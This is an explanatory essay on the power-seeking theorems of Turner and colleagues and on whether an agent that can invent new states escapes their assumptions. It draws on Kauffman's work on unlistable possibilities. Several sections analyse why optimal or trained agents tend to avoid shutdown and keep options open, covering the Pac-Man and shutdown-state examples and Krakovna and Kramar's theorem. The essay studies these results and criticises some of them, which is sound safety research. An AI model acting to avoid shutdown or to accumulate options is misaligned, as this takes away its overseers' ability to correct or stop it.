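# Option Creation and Power-Seeking in Open-Ended Environments Without a Fixed State Set

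## What do power-seeking theorems prove about options?

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about how an agent will behave when an observer knows its environment but not its goal. They all show that, for most goals, the best course of action keeps many possible futures open. They formalize instrumental convergence, the earlier thesis that some means, such as money or staying alive, are useful for most final goals. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed that thesis informally in 2008 and 2012. Much of the interest in the theorems comes from AI safety researchers, who want to know whether a capable machine would resist shutdown almost regardless of its goal.

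An agent stands at a fork in a path. The left branch leads to a dead end that the agent can never leave. The right branch leads to a workshop with enough timber for one project, where the agent can build a boat and keep it for good, build a cart and keep it for good, or sit idle forever. An observer who does not know what the agent wants would still bet that it goes right. The theorems formalize that bet by counting the lasting situations on each branch, which are one on the left and three on the right. But the count includes only the situations listed by whoever described the workshop. If the agent invented a windmill there, it would open a future that the count left out. Proofs that rely on a complete list of situations do not obviously cover an agent that can add to the list.

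The central results come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. Most later theorems build on their model, as Thorstad (2026) notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critical study of the whole line of argument.

### The model and its options

The theorems concern agents that act in a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of step-by-step choice. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the states that may come next. Those probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached its present state. One can draw an MDP with few states as a graph, with a node for each state and an arrow for each action, as Murphy does in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

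The state set is the complete list of situations possible in the model. The fork example has five states: the fork itself, the dead end, the workshop, the boat and the cart. A state covers the entire situation, not just the agent's position, so "the boat" is short for a world in which the agent has built a boat and has no timber left. A state is reachable from another if some sequence of actions leads there with nonzero probability. The agent can reach the boat from the workshop, but it cannot leave the dead end.

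A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. A reward function assigns a number to every state and represents the agent's goal. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the agent values later rewards. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t, so at γ = 0.5, a reward two steps away counts for a quarter of its original value. An optimal policy collects the largest possible discounted total. Turner and colleagues begin with an MDP that has no reward function. They hold the states and transitions fixed and ask how optimal behaviour changes as the reward function varies, which lets them prove results about agents whose goals are unknown.

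An option here is a whole future that the agent can bring about, rather than a single next move. For each policy, Turner and colleagues record how much discounted time the agent spends in each state, and they call this record a visit distribution. With γ = 0.9, an agent that goes left spends 1 unit of discounted time at the fork and 9 units at the dead end (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on). The policy's value is the sum of each state's time multiplied by its reward. The more visit distributions are available from a state, the more options the agent has there. It has one option at the dead end and three at the workshop.

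In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the word "option" also refers to a skill that runs over several steps, such as opening a door. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), following 1999 work by Sutton and colleagues, defines an option by three parts: the states in which the skill can start, the policy the agent follows while it runs, and the probability of stopping in each state. Such skills can make learning and planning much faster. They do not expand what the agent could in principle achieve because, as Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, single-step actions are always enough to represent an optimal policy. An agent that learns to open doors therefore gains an option in the hierarchical sense, but not in the sense that matters here if it could already have turned the handle through a lucky sequence of small movements.

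### POWER

Philosophers have offered many accounts of power. Turner and colleagues take up the one on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they make it a number, which they write in capitals:

$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here s is the state whose POWER is being measured, and R is a reward function. The optimal value, V*, is the largest discounted total reward that an agent with that reward function can collect starting from s. E is the average over reward functions drawn from a probability distribution D. The core of the formula is therefore how well an agent could do from s, on average over the goals it might have.

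The other two parts of the formula are corrections. The agent receives R(s), the reward of its current state, whatever it does next. Turner and colleagues subtract this reward because it reflects luck rather than control. The fraction in front corrects for discounted totals growing without limit as γ approaches 1. At the dead end with γ = 0.9, the total is ten times the dead end's reward. Subtracting the present step leaves nine times the reward, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives the reward itself. The fraction thus turns the total into a kind of average per step, which can be compared across agents with different discount factors.

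Suppose D draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The dead end then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. From the workshop, the agent can settle in whichever of three states has the highest reward, so the workshop's POWER is 3/4, the expected maximum of three draws. In general, the expected maximum of n draws is n/(n + 1), and no state's POWER can exceed the expected reward of the best state on the whole list. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. This definition only compares actions and sets no threshold at which an agent counts as power-seeking.

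The answer depends on D, however. If D puts all its weight on one reward function that gives 1 at the dead end and 0 elsewhere, the dead end has the most POWER in the model. A sceptic could therefore attribute the workshop's apparent power solely to a convenient choice of D. Turner and colleagues needed a way to compare the two branches that did not depend on that choice.

### A vote among permuted goals

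The theorems start from any reward function and permute it, reassigning the same rewards to different states. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that can be made this way. Suppose the dead end is worth 10, the workshop 6, the boat 3, the cart 1 and the fork 0. Five different rewards can be assigned to five states in 120 ways, so the orbit has 120 members. Each member is a goal with the same five rewards but a different ranking of the states.

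Turner and colleagues liken the next step to a vote. Each member of the orbit votes for the branch that scores higher under it, and the claim that right beats left "for most reward functions" means that right never loses such a vote, whichever reward function one started from. They allow the starting point to be a distribution over reward functions as well, since one can shuffle a distribution in the same way. For two quantities f₁ and f₂, such as the POWER of two states, f₁ is at least f₂ for most distributions when, for every D,

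$$\big|\{D'\in \text{orbit}(D): f_1(D')>f_2(D')\}\big|\;\ge\;\big|\{D'\in \text{orbit}(D): f_1(D')<f_2(D')\}\big|$$

This definition of "most" allows ties, which makes it weaker than the ordinary meaning. It is also stronger in another respect, because the inequality has to hold separately in the orbit of every D.

How much this tells us about real agents is disputed. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the reward function it has, not on permutations of it. In Thorstad's example, a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. The orbit also contains the reward function with those values swapped, but that does not mean the person could easily have had it. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible acts increases the number of permutations without making a criminal career any more likely. The objection is sound, and Turner and colleagues partly concede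 it. They note that their count weights every member of an orbit equally, whereas designers try to specify good reward functions and some members will be more likely than others. The count describes the space of possible goals, so predicting what an agent will do requires a further premise about how agents come by their goals.

### Three theorems

The first result (Proposition 6.6) is that states with more options have more POWER for most reward functions. Here, one state has at least as many options as another if its set of visit distributions contains a copy of the other's. This means that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every future available from the second state into one available from the first. For example, swapping the labels "dead end" and "workshop" turns "stay at the dead end for ever" into "stay at the workshop for ever", which an agent in the workshop can do.

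The proof pairs each arrangement of rewards that favors the dead end with one that favors the workshop. In the example above, the dead end gives 10 a step and the workshop offers at best 6. Swapping their rewards leaves the dead end with at most what the workshop could offer before, here 6, and the workshop with at least what the dead end gave before, here 10, so the workshop now does better. No two arrangements share a partner, because repeating the swap restores the original arrangement. At least as many arrangements therefore favor the workshop as favor the dead end. The same argument works for distributions over reward functions, and it does not require computing an optimal policy.

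Proposition 6.9 extends the idea from states to actions. Suppose the set of futures that begin with going right contains a copy of the set that begin with going left, the agent cannot return to the fork after going left, and no third action leads into either branch. Then going right seeks more POWER for most reward functions and is also optimal for most of them. This holds at every discount rate, though the size of the majority can vary. An agent with γ = 0 looks only one step ahead, so it compares the dead end with the workshop and prefers each equally often across reward functions. As γ rises, the boat and the cart begin to affect its choice, and the majority of reward functions that favor going right grows.

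Turner and colleagues show that the two halves of that conclusion are distinct, since an action can lead to a state with more POWER and still be less likely to be optimal. In their small example environment, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3, but north-east is optimal with probability 2/3 and north with probability 1/3. This can happen because POWER averages how well the agent does across goals, while optimality depends only on which action is best for each goal, and a detour to a powerful state may not be worthwhile for most goals. The separation of the branches rules out such cases.

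Exact step-for-step copies of whole futures are rare in realistic environments. Theorem 6.13 does not require them, because it considers only agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time. For such an agent, only the state or loop of states in which it ends up matters. Call this its final cycle. If one set of final cycles contains a copy of a second set, and neither overlaps with the cycles outside the two sets, then for most reward functions an optimal agent is at least as likely to end in the first set as in the second.

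From the fork, the agent can reach four final cycles, each a single state: the dead end on the left, and the idle workshop, the boat and the cart on the right. An agent that maximises average reward goes to whichever of the four has the highest reward. If the rewards are all different and their ranking is random, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4. In the orbit of 120 reward functions, going right is optimal for 90 and going left for 30.

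The application that made the paper well known replaces the dead end with shutdown. Modellers often represent a switched-off agent by one state that it cannot leave, which is a single final cycle, and there are usually many others. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost lands in a "game over" state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of final cycles. The optimal player therefore avoids the ghost for most reward functions, including the great majority of those unrelated to the game's score. The theorem concerns where the agent ends up, not its route. It implies that a robot tends not to stay for good at any particular spot in the middle of a room, but not that it avoids passing through that spot. All three results are about optimal policies in finite MDPs. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to apply more broadly, but they say they have not proved that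 a superintelligent machine would seek power.

### Agents that are not optimal

Hardly any real agent is optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker property called retargetability. It treats a decision-maker as a rule that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and returns the probability of choosing an outcome from a set A or from a set B. The rule is retargetable from A to B if some permutation turns every parameter that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. Swapping the dead end and the workshop did this for an optimal agent. With such a permutation, the pairing of votes works as before, regardless of why the rule responds to the swap.

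They also give a lower bound on the size of the majority, which the earlier theorems left open. Suppose there are n permutations instead of one, and they never send two A-leaning parameters to the same place. Then each A-leaning parameter has n counterparts of its own that favour B, so at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit favours B or is indifferent. The right-hand branch of the fork contains three copies of the left, one each for the idle workshop, the boat and the cart, so n = 3 and the fraction is at least 3/4, which agrees with the direct count.

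Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a Pac-Man game with three possible outcomes: the ghost, a cherry or an apple. The outcomes have utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A fruit has the highest utility in four of the six possible orders, so a player who maximises utility picks a fruit in those four and the ghost in the other two. A player who minimises utility also picks a fruit in four of the six. A "Boltzmann-rational" player, who chooses at random but favours higher utilities exponentially, does so in four orders with high probability. A player who chooses at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always picks a fruit in the two orders where the ghost is worth 0, and is equally likely to pick a fruit or the ghost in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli prove the general result for these rules, several others, and any rule whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available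 outcomes.

A rule that always runs into the ghost, whatever its parameter, is not retargetable. Neither is a learning algorithm that is too weak to find the larger set of outcomes. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts in a room that is hard to escape, and far more screens are possible outside that room than inside it. An agent that simply picked its favourite among the screens reachable in 1,000 steps would leave the room for most reward functions. But the DQN algorithm never learns to leave, so changing its reward cannot make it do so. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better algorithms are more retargetable because they explore more. If so, the number of possible outcomes helps predict an agent's behaviour only to the extent that the agent can find those outcomes.

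Turner and Tadepalli's results are more general only in the agents they cover. They still compare one set of given outcomes with another. Their formal treatment begins by supposing that there are d outcomes, and the permutations rearrange those d items. The theorem about n permutations does not itself assume a finite environment, but they write that they do not see how to apply it to, for example, partially observable processes with infinitely many states.

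### Where the list enters

Turner and colleagues' proofs use an MDP whose states and actions are finite in number and fixed from the outset. Policies, reachable states and visit distributions are all defined over that fixed set of states. For example, a policy assigns an action to each state in the set, so it specifies no action for a state outside it.

The fixed state set is also built into the reward function, which assigns a number to each state. The value of a future is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by the time the agent spends there. A windmill that is not among the five states of the fork has no assigned reward. Its reward is therefore undefined, rather than zero or unknown, and so is the value of going to the workshop to invent it.

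The list of states also determines the group of permutations, which in turn determines the orbit, the swap used in each proof and the meaning of "most". Five states have 120 permutations and six have 720, so adding a sixth state changes the orbit over which the majority is counted as well as the result. Thorstad observes that adding enough states to the shutdown branch would reverse the majority. Turner and Tadepalli can let d count trajectories or physical objects instead of states, but the modeller still fixes d before the agent has made anything.

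## Is an invention a new state or an old one newly reached?

The windmill could be missing from the workshop's list for several reasons, and not all of them are problems for the theorems. An invention may make a listed state *newly reachable*. It may add a *newly conceived* state to the agent's model, although an observer had already listed it. Or it may open an *unlistable* possibility that nobody, however well informed, could have written down beforehand.

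### A bridge, a screwdriver and money

Suppose an agent stands on the near bank of a river. It can stay there or spend one step building a permanent bridge. The far bank has three meadows, and the agent can settle for good in any one of them. The modeller lists five states: the near bank without a bridge, the near bank with one, and the three meadows.

Building the bridge brings the three meadows closer, but they were reachable from the start, because the agent could build the bridge and then cross it. In every MDP, whatever an agent can reach after an action, it could already reach before by taking that action first. The set of reachable states can therefore shrink as the agent moves, but it never grows.

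POWER depends on that distance. Suppose each state's reward is a uniform draw, as in the workshop example. After the bridge is built, the agent can settle at once in the best of four states, so its POWER is 4/5 at any discount rate. Before building, an agent with γ close to 0 in effect chooses between the two states one step away, and its POWER is about 2/3. With γ close to 1, the delay barely reduces the agent's return, so it can settle in the best of all five states and its POWER is about 5/6. Building therefore raises the POWER of an impatient agent and slightly lowers that of a patient one, because the agent can no longer settle on the unbridged bank.

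None of this affects the proofs. The five states are fixed, and if their rewards all differ, an agent that maximises average reward builds the bridge under 96 of the 120 permutations of the states. The theorems already cover any invention that is included in the fixed set of states.

If an agent has never thought of bridges, its model may contain only the near bank, while the observer's contains all five states. The observer's count is still correct, but it no longer predicts what the agent does, because moving the rewards among the meadows has no effect on an agent that has no plan for getting there. Thinking of a bridge expands the agent's model without changing the world. Decision theorists study such agents in work on unawareness.

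A new use for a screwdriver leaves the object itself unchanged. A modeller who tracks the position of every object in a room already has a state in which the screwdriver is wedged under the door, but a modeller whose only states are "screw tight" and "screw loose" does not. So whether the new use was already among the states depends on how the modeller defined them. Kauffman (2013), in *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, goes further, arguing that no list of uses could be complete. His examples include opening a can of paint, tying the screwdriver to a stick to make a fishing spear, and renting out the spear for 5% of the catch.

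That last use depends on ownership and contracts as much as on steel, and money depends almost entirely on such arrangements. A metal disc is physically the same before and after people accept it as payment. A model with a state for every combination of traders' habits would include the one in which everybody accepts the disc, so money would be newly reachable in that model, though newly conceived for a trader who had only ever bartered. The case for calling money unlistable rests on later developments such as mortgage refinancing, which nobody could have explained to people without lending unless they explained lending first. Some possibilities can only be described in terms that earlier inventions supply, and Kauffman extends his argument to economies, legal systems and culture for reasons of this kind.

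### The argument that nobody can list life's possibilities

The fullest version of the argument concerns biology. In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) argue roughly as follows.

1. Physicists can state a system's phase space before they work out how the system moves. The phase space is the set of all values that the relevant quantities can take, such as the positions and momenta of the balls on a billiard table.
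2. In evolution the relevant quantities are functions. Selection acts on whole organisms, so what matters about an organ is what it does to keep the organism alive and reproducing.
3. Any part of an organism has an indefinite number of effects that could become functions in some environment, and no procedure can list them.
4. Selection reveals which effects became functions only after the fact. Each new function adds a quantity to the phase space that nobody could have named earlier.
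5. An organism and its niche define each other, so nobody can state the niche in advance either.

They conclude that no law entails the course of evolution, and that nobody can write equations of motion for it or could solve such equations if we had them. They describe evolution in terms of enablement rather than cause, meaning that one development makes another possible without bringing it about.

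Longo and colleagues' main example is the swim bladder, the gas-filled sac that lets a fish hover at a given depth. They argue that it derives from the lungs of lungfish. Water got into some lungs, leaving a sac of air and water that evolved a new function, neutral buoyancy. Selection favoured the bladder because it helped fish float, but it also provided a place where a worm or a bacterium might evolve to live, a side effect that was not selected for. They ask whether anyone could name all the new uses that human organs might evolve to serve in the next three million years. They answer no, because nobody can list every environment that might select for such a use, or know when the list is complete.

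A state set can grow without difficulty if the additions are of a familiar kind. Longo and colleagues point out that physicists routinely handle systems in which the number of particles, and therefore the number of dimensions of the phase space, varies. Physicists can assign a probability to each possible increase because a new electron has the same properties as every other electron. A sixth state for the workshop would be just as easy to handle if it were a second boat. Hearing, which arose from the jaw bones of early vertebrates, was a different kind of addition because no earlier description had a place for it.

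The argument depends most on the third premise, which has the weakest support. Kauffman argues that no algorithm can list the uses of a screwdriver because their number is indefinite and they have no natural order like that of the whole numbers. This conclusion doesn't follow. A computer can list every possible English sentence, shortest first and then alphabetically, and any use that English can describe will appear somewhere in that list, among a vast amount of nonsense. The computer lacks a test that picks out the real uses. Longo and colleagues defend the premise better by arguing that describing a new function may take new words, or new meanings for old ones, which make sense only once the function exists. The sentence about the mortgage could have been on the list for centuries without anyone being able to understand it as a possibility.

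A later paper, *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022), goes further and argues that no mathematics based on set theory could deduce the evolution of life, because nobody can list the uses of an object. This claim is too strong, since mathematicians routinely reason about the real numbers, which nobody can list either. To reason about a set, they need a definition of it, and the uses of a screwdriver have no such definition.

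### The reply from fixed physics

A physicist can object that all this concerns only how people describe the world. Fish, bladders and worms are arrangements of particles, and those arrangements were possible before any fish existed. On this view, evolution and invention only move matter from one possible arrangement to another, so every invention is a listable state that has become reachable.

Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022) set out this reply in detail in *Biocosmology* before answering it. Quantum mechanics implies, at least in principle, one complete state space for the molecules of a cell, which includes every way that every molecule made from the cell's atoms could fold. They estimate that the observable universe has about $e^{10^{124}}$ possible configurations, a figure they derive from the entropy of the cosmic horizon. This number is finite, so if it is right, a complete list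 of configurations exists.

In *Stuart Kauffman's Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible*, van der Merwe asks what determines which things belong to Kauffman's "adjacent possible", the things that can come about next from what exists now. Natural law can't determine this, because Kauffman holds that life unfolds free of such laws, and neither can human intuition, because he holds that people do not know what is possible. But if nothing determines it, anything could be possible next, which Kauffman presumably does not believe. Van der Merwe doubts that the theory can avoid this problem.

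Cortês and colleagues argue that one can count physical states but not functions. There are 20²⁰⁰ possible proteins 200 amino acids long, and a physicist can define that set exactly. But the same protein may speed up a reaction, absorb light, bear a load or serve as a track for a molecular motor, and the researchers see no way to count the roles it might come to play.

If physics is strictly finite, this answer is wrong as a claim about what exists. A finite number of physical states can be grouped in only finitely many ways, and can form only finitely many histories of any given length. If a function is a set of such histories, such as all those in which a sac keeps a fish afloat, then the number of functions is finite too. The answer still holds as a claim about what anyone could write down. Cortês and colleagues consider a simplified cell with 1,000 genes, each coding for 1,000 amino acids.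 It has 20 to the power of one million possible genomes, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No agent made of those atoms could store a list of the genomes, let alone a list of their possible uses.

### Goals come in coarser terms

One could try to apply the power-seeking theorems directly to the physical configurations, where no invention could ever add a state, but the result would have little to do with agents. The attempt is open to us because a proof about a finite set does not require anyone to have written the set down.

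An MDP must have actions, but a complete physical description of a deterministic world has none, because each state has only one successor and the agent's body and deliberations are part of the state. Actions appear only when a modeller describes the world more coarsely, separating the agent from its surroundings and leaving open what it will do.

Goals are also coarse. Someone who wants a windmill is equally content with any of an immense number of arrangements of atoms that count as the same windmill. Permuting rewards over those arrangements would produce goals that reward a windmill but penalise the same windmill with one atom out of place. Nobody could hold or act on nearly any of the goals in such an orbit, so a result that holds for most of them would be weak evidence about what windmill builders do.

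The list of states that matters for predicting an agent is the one it uses to frame its goals and plans, and that list can change while the physics stays fixed. A person who sees a screwdriver only as a tool for screws may treat all the places it could lie on the floor as one state. Once the person thinks of using it as a wedge, "under the door" becomes a separate state. Which groupings are useful depends on the purpose. Cortês and colleagues note that if we divide a cell into boxes larger than a typical molecule and record the density of each kind of atom in each box, a living cell looks much the same as one that has just died. A doctor needs a description that distinguishes the two.

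The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Cortês and colleagues, who disagree among themselves about reductionism, note that a reductionist will call the states newly occupied and an opponent will call them newly emergent, but both do the same calculations. For the study of power-seeking, the physical reply shows that states may exist in the world even if they cannot be listed, but it does not provide a list that an agent or its observer could use.

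### Novelty without new states

A part of a finite system can also keep producing novelty even though it has only a small number of possible states. In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) start from the fact that a finite deterministic system left to itself must eventually repeat. A row of w cells, each either 0 or 1, has 2^w states, so under a fixed rule it must return to an earlier state within 2^w steps. They call this limit the Poincaré recurrence time.

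They then split a system into two interacting parts, an "organism" and an "environment", and define two properties of the organism. Its evolution is unbounded if its sequence of states, or of the rules that govern it, does not repeat within the recurrence time of an equivalent isolated organism. It is innovative if no isolated organism could produce the same sequence of states under any fixed rule. They count a run as open-ended when it has both properties.

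Adams and colleagues tested these definitions on elementary cellular automata, rows of cells in which each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours, under one of 256 possible rules. An isolated row always keeps the same rule, so it can never count as open-ended. They let the organism's rule change in three ways. In the first version, the change depended on the organism's state, its current rule and the environment. In the second, the organism took its rule from the state of an eight-cell environment. In the third, each part of the rule had a 50% chance of flipping at every step. The percentages of sampled runs that were open-ended are as follows, with the environment in the first version as wide as the organism.

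| Organism width (cells) | Rule depends on organism and environment | Rule taken from environment | Rule changes at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.0052 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 0.70 | 0.00047 |

At a width of eight, Adams and colleagues found no open-ended runs in the second and third versions. In the first, a larger environment helped. Organisms of seven cells were open-ended in 5.34% of runs when the environment was two and a half times as wide, and in none when it was half as wide. They conclude that only the version in which the organism's state influences its own rule scales up. The data support this with some reservations, because the systems are tiny, the figures vary erratically from one width to the next, and even with the largest environment the share of open-ended runs fell from 28.14% at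 three cells to 5.34% at seven. More than 99% of runs in the other two versions also showed innovation, so innovation on its own was easy to achieve.

An organism of three cells has eight states, all known before the first run. Only the order in which it passed through them was new. Someone who watched only the organism could not model it as an MDP, because the same row of cells may lead to different successors at different times. In the two deterministic versions, including the environment and the current rule in the state removes this problem, and the enlarged system then repeats like any other finite deterministic system. Part of a system can therefore seem to produce endless novelty even when the whole has a fixed set of states. However, these automata have no goals, and nothing in them corresponds to putting an old thing to a new use.

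### Can an algorithm find a new use?

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) claim that algorithms cannot find new uses for things. If they are right, artificial agents can create options only by moving among the states their designers listed. Their argument concerns affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to an agent with goals. An engine block can serve as a paperweight, the chassis of a tractor or a tool for cracking coconuts, and nobody can deduce one of these uses from another. An algorithm, they say, works by deduction from an ontology, a stock of objects, properties and relations that its designers fixed, explicitly or through the choice of training data. It can recombine what is in the ontology, as a child recombines Lego bricks, but it cannot go beyond it, as the child does by using sticky tape and a cutter so that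 the bricks no longer have a fixed set of shapes and connections.

They accept that a planning program could find the coconut trick if someone had told it that engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. They deny that a robot could discover it by exploring. The robot might learn by bumping into the block that it is hard and sharp, but would have no reason to treat this as more important than the fact that the block slides to the left. If the solution takes several such steps and progress shows only at the end, they expect the robot to depend on luck. Their underlying reason is that an algorithm wants nothing, so nothing in its surroundings is relevant to it. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, repeats that only living systems can set their own goals.

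Part of the case rests on Roli and colleagues' claim that the inputs to a current AI program entirely determine its outputs, with no contribution from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, disagreed, arguing that a language model's learned weights and the text it has already processed are such a history.

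The central inference also has a gap, because even if nobody can list all the uses of an engine block, an algorithm might still find one more. Roli and colleagues accept that some programs produce output that nobody can predict without running them. The line between recombination and true novelty is also less firm than the Lego comparison suggests. Their example of human improvisation is a leak stopped with a cork, a waxed rag and duct tape, which in everyday terms is also a recombination.

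Mathematics is a test case because Roli and colleagues say explicitly that the insights behind mathematical discovery are not algorithmic. They compare the mathematician to someone stumbling through a series of dark rooms and finding the light switch in each, and they use the same comparison to explain why the robot must fail. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, which *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) cites. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network, and a linear-time algorithm finds it with work that grows only in proportion to the network's size. Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were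 "entirely generated by AI"; they verified and simplified the result. A day later OpenAI released an AI-found algorithm for linear programming, the problem of maximizing some quantity within linear limits. The number of arithmetic steps it takes does not depend on how many digits the numbers have, as Sophie Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026).

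The systems that found these methods run on digital computers, so they are algorithms in Roli and colleagues' sense. The claim about mathematical insight is therefore false. This also weakens the argument about the robot, since a computer evidently need not rely on blind luck to find a long chain of steps with no visible progress until the end.

The two algorithms were still found within a given formal space. Every program is a finite string of symbols, and one could list all such strings in order of length, so both algorithms were on a list that anyone could have defined decades ago. People had also fixed the problems, the permitted operations and the standard of success. In the terms used for the bridge, the algorithms were newly conceived but not unlistable. Neither algorithm is a new use for a physical object, as cracking a coconut with an engine block is. The claim about new uses therefore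 remains open, as does the claim that algorithms cannot set their own goals. A fair test would need a machine to find such a use without being told which properties of the block to attend to.

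## What happens to the proofs when states can be added or divided?

The power-seeking theorems are all proved for a given list of states, so a longer list can reverse the majority they predict without showing any error in the proofs.

Suppose an agent at a junction maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so only the state in which it ends up matters. Road A leads to a valley with two villages, and the agent can settle permanently in either. Road B leads to a workshop where, in the modeller's list of states, the agent can only sit idle forever. Neither road leads back. The three final states have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. A village has the highest reward in four of the six possible orders, so Road A is best in 2/3 of them.

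But the modeller has missed that the workshop holds tools and enough material for one project. An agent that spends time there can invent a windmill, a kiln or a loom and keep it permanently. There are therefore six final states, and four are on road B. If all six have different rewards, the highest is on road B in 480 of the 720 possible rankings, or two thirds, which is the same majority as before but now favours the other road.

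The theorem about final states still holds for both lists. Its claim is conditional, that if one set of final states contains a copy of another, most goals favour the larger set. On the short list the villages contain a copy of the idle workshop, and on the long list the workshop's four states contain a copy of the villages. A modeller who applies the theorem to the short list therefore predicts the wrong road.

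The prediction fails only if the agent knows more than the modeller. If the agent has also never thought of a windmill, it will choose among three final states, and the short list describes that choice correctly.

A modeller can sometimes work out which road most rankings favour without listing every state. Suppose road A has a listed final states and x unlisted ones, and road B has b and y. Road A is then best under a fraction (a + x)/(a + b + x + y) of the rankings, so it keeps its majority as long as y − x < a − b. In the example, one invention at the workshop would produce a tie, and two would give the workshop the majority.

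The result about shutdown is safer than most when states can be added, because an agent that has been switched off invents nothing. Any options its inventions could create are available only if it stays on. People may go on inventing things without it, but the agent cannot choose among the futures that follow, so they do not count as several options for it.

### What is a windmill worth?

Counting how many goals favor an option after states have been added requires goals defined on the enlarged state set. A reward function defined only on the original states gives no reward for a new state, such as one with a windmill, and any way of assigning that reward adds an assumption.

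Zero is not a neutral reward for the inventions. Adding a constant to every reward never changes what an average-reward maximiser does, so on the short list the rewards 3, 2 and 1 express the same goal as −97, −98 and −99. But if the inventions are worth zero, an agent with the first set of rewards settles in a village, while an agent with the second set goes to the workshop and builds something.

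The vote also depends on whether the zeros can move to other states. If we permute 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 over all six final states, road B wins 4/6 of the time, as before. If we keep the zeros on the inventions and permute only the other rewards, road A wins 4/6 of the time. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem allows such restrictions by counting only permuted goals that belong to an allowed set, but it requires the permutations used in the proof to keep goals within that set. A rule that inventions are worth nothing violates this requirement, because swapping the rewards of a village and the windmill produces a goal that the rule forbids.

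We could instead draw the new rewards at random from the same distribution as the old ones. Road B is then best with probability 4/6, but only because this assumes that a windmill is as likely as a village to be the best option. The probability changes if the agent already knows what the listed places are worth. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the better village is worth 0.9, idling is worth less, and only the rewards of the three inventions are drawn uniformly at random. The best invention then beats the village with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If the better village is worth only 0.6, the probability is about 78%.

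Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, prove a theorem for a related case, in which training has constrained some rewards and left others free. They divide the states into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. The agent's behaviour in training is evidence about its goal, but many goals fit that behaviour equally well. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent whose goal is the coin and an agent whose goal is the end of the level act alike until somebody moves the coin. Krakovna and Kramar call the goals that fit the training behaviour the training-compatible goal set and assume that the agent acquires one of them at random.

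A compatible goal stays compatible when the rewards of unvisited states are permuted. The agent then enters a new situation in which one action shuts it down. For each compatible goal that favours shutdown, the proof swaps the reward of the shutdown state with that of another unvisited state that the agent can keep returning to. If there are n such states and the agent is patient enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. Rewards must not be negative, since an agent might otherwise accept shutdown to avoid further losses.

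The unvisited states are new to the agent, but the theorem still requires a finite list that contains them. It also assumes that the agent cannot get from the new situation back to any state it visited in training. This matters because permuting the unknown rewards among themselves does not determine how they compare with the known ones. At the junction, suppose training has fixed the villages' rewards at 5 and 4, and the four states at the workshop have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order. No permutation of those four makes road B best. If the 3 were a 9, every permutation would make it best.

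### Goals built from features

Designers usually reward features the agent can observe, such as points in a game or ore in a chest, rather than assigning a reward to each state separately. The goal is then a short list of weights, one for each feature, and a state's reward is the weighted sum of its features. Turner has reworked the vote for such goals by permuting the weights instead of the states' rewards.

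In Turner's example, an agent can go left, where there are two final states, or right, where there are three. Both states on the left are triangles, while those on the right include a circle and a star. If reward depends only on shape, a goal consists of three weights, one for each shape, and two of the shapes are available only on the right. Going right is therefore best under at least 2/3 of the permutations of the weights, whereas the original theorem guaranteed only half. Turner and Tadepalli treat the game Montezuma's Revenge similarly, with a goal consisting of four weights, for keys, swords, torches and amulets, however many screens the game can display.

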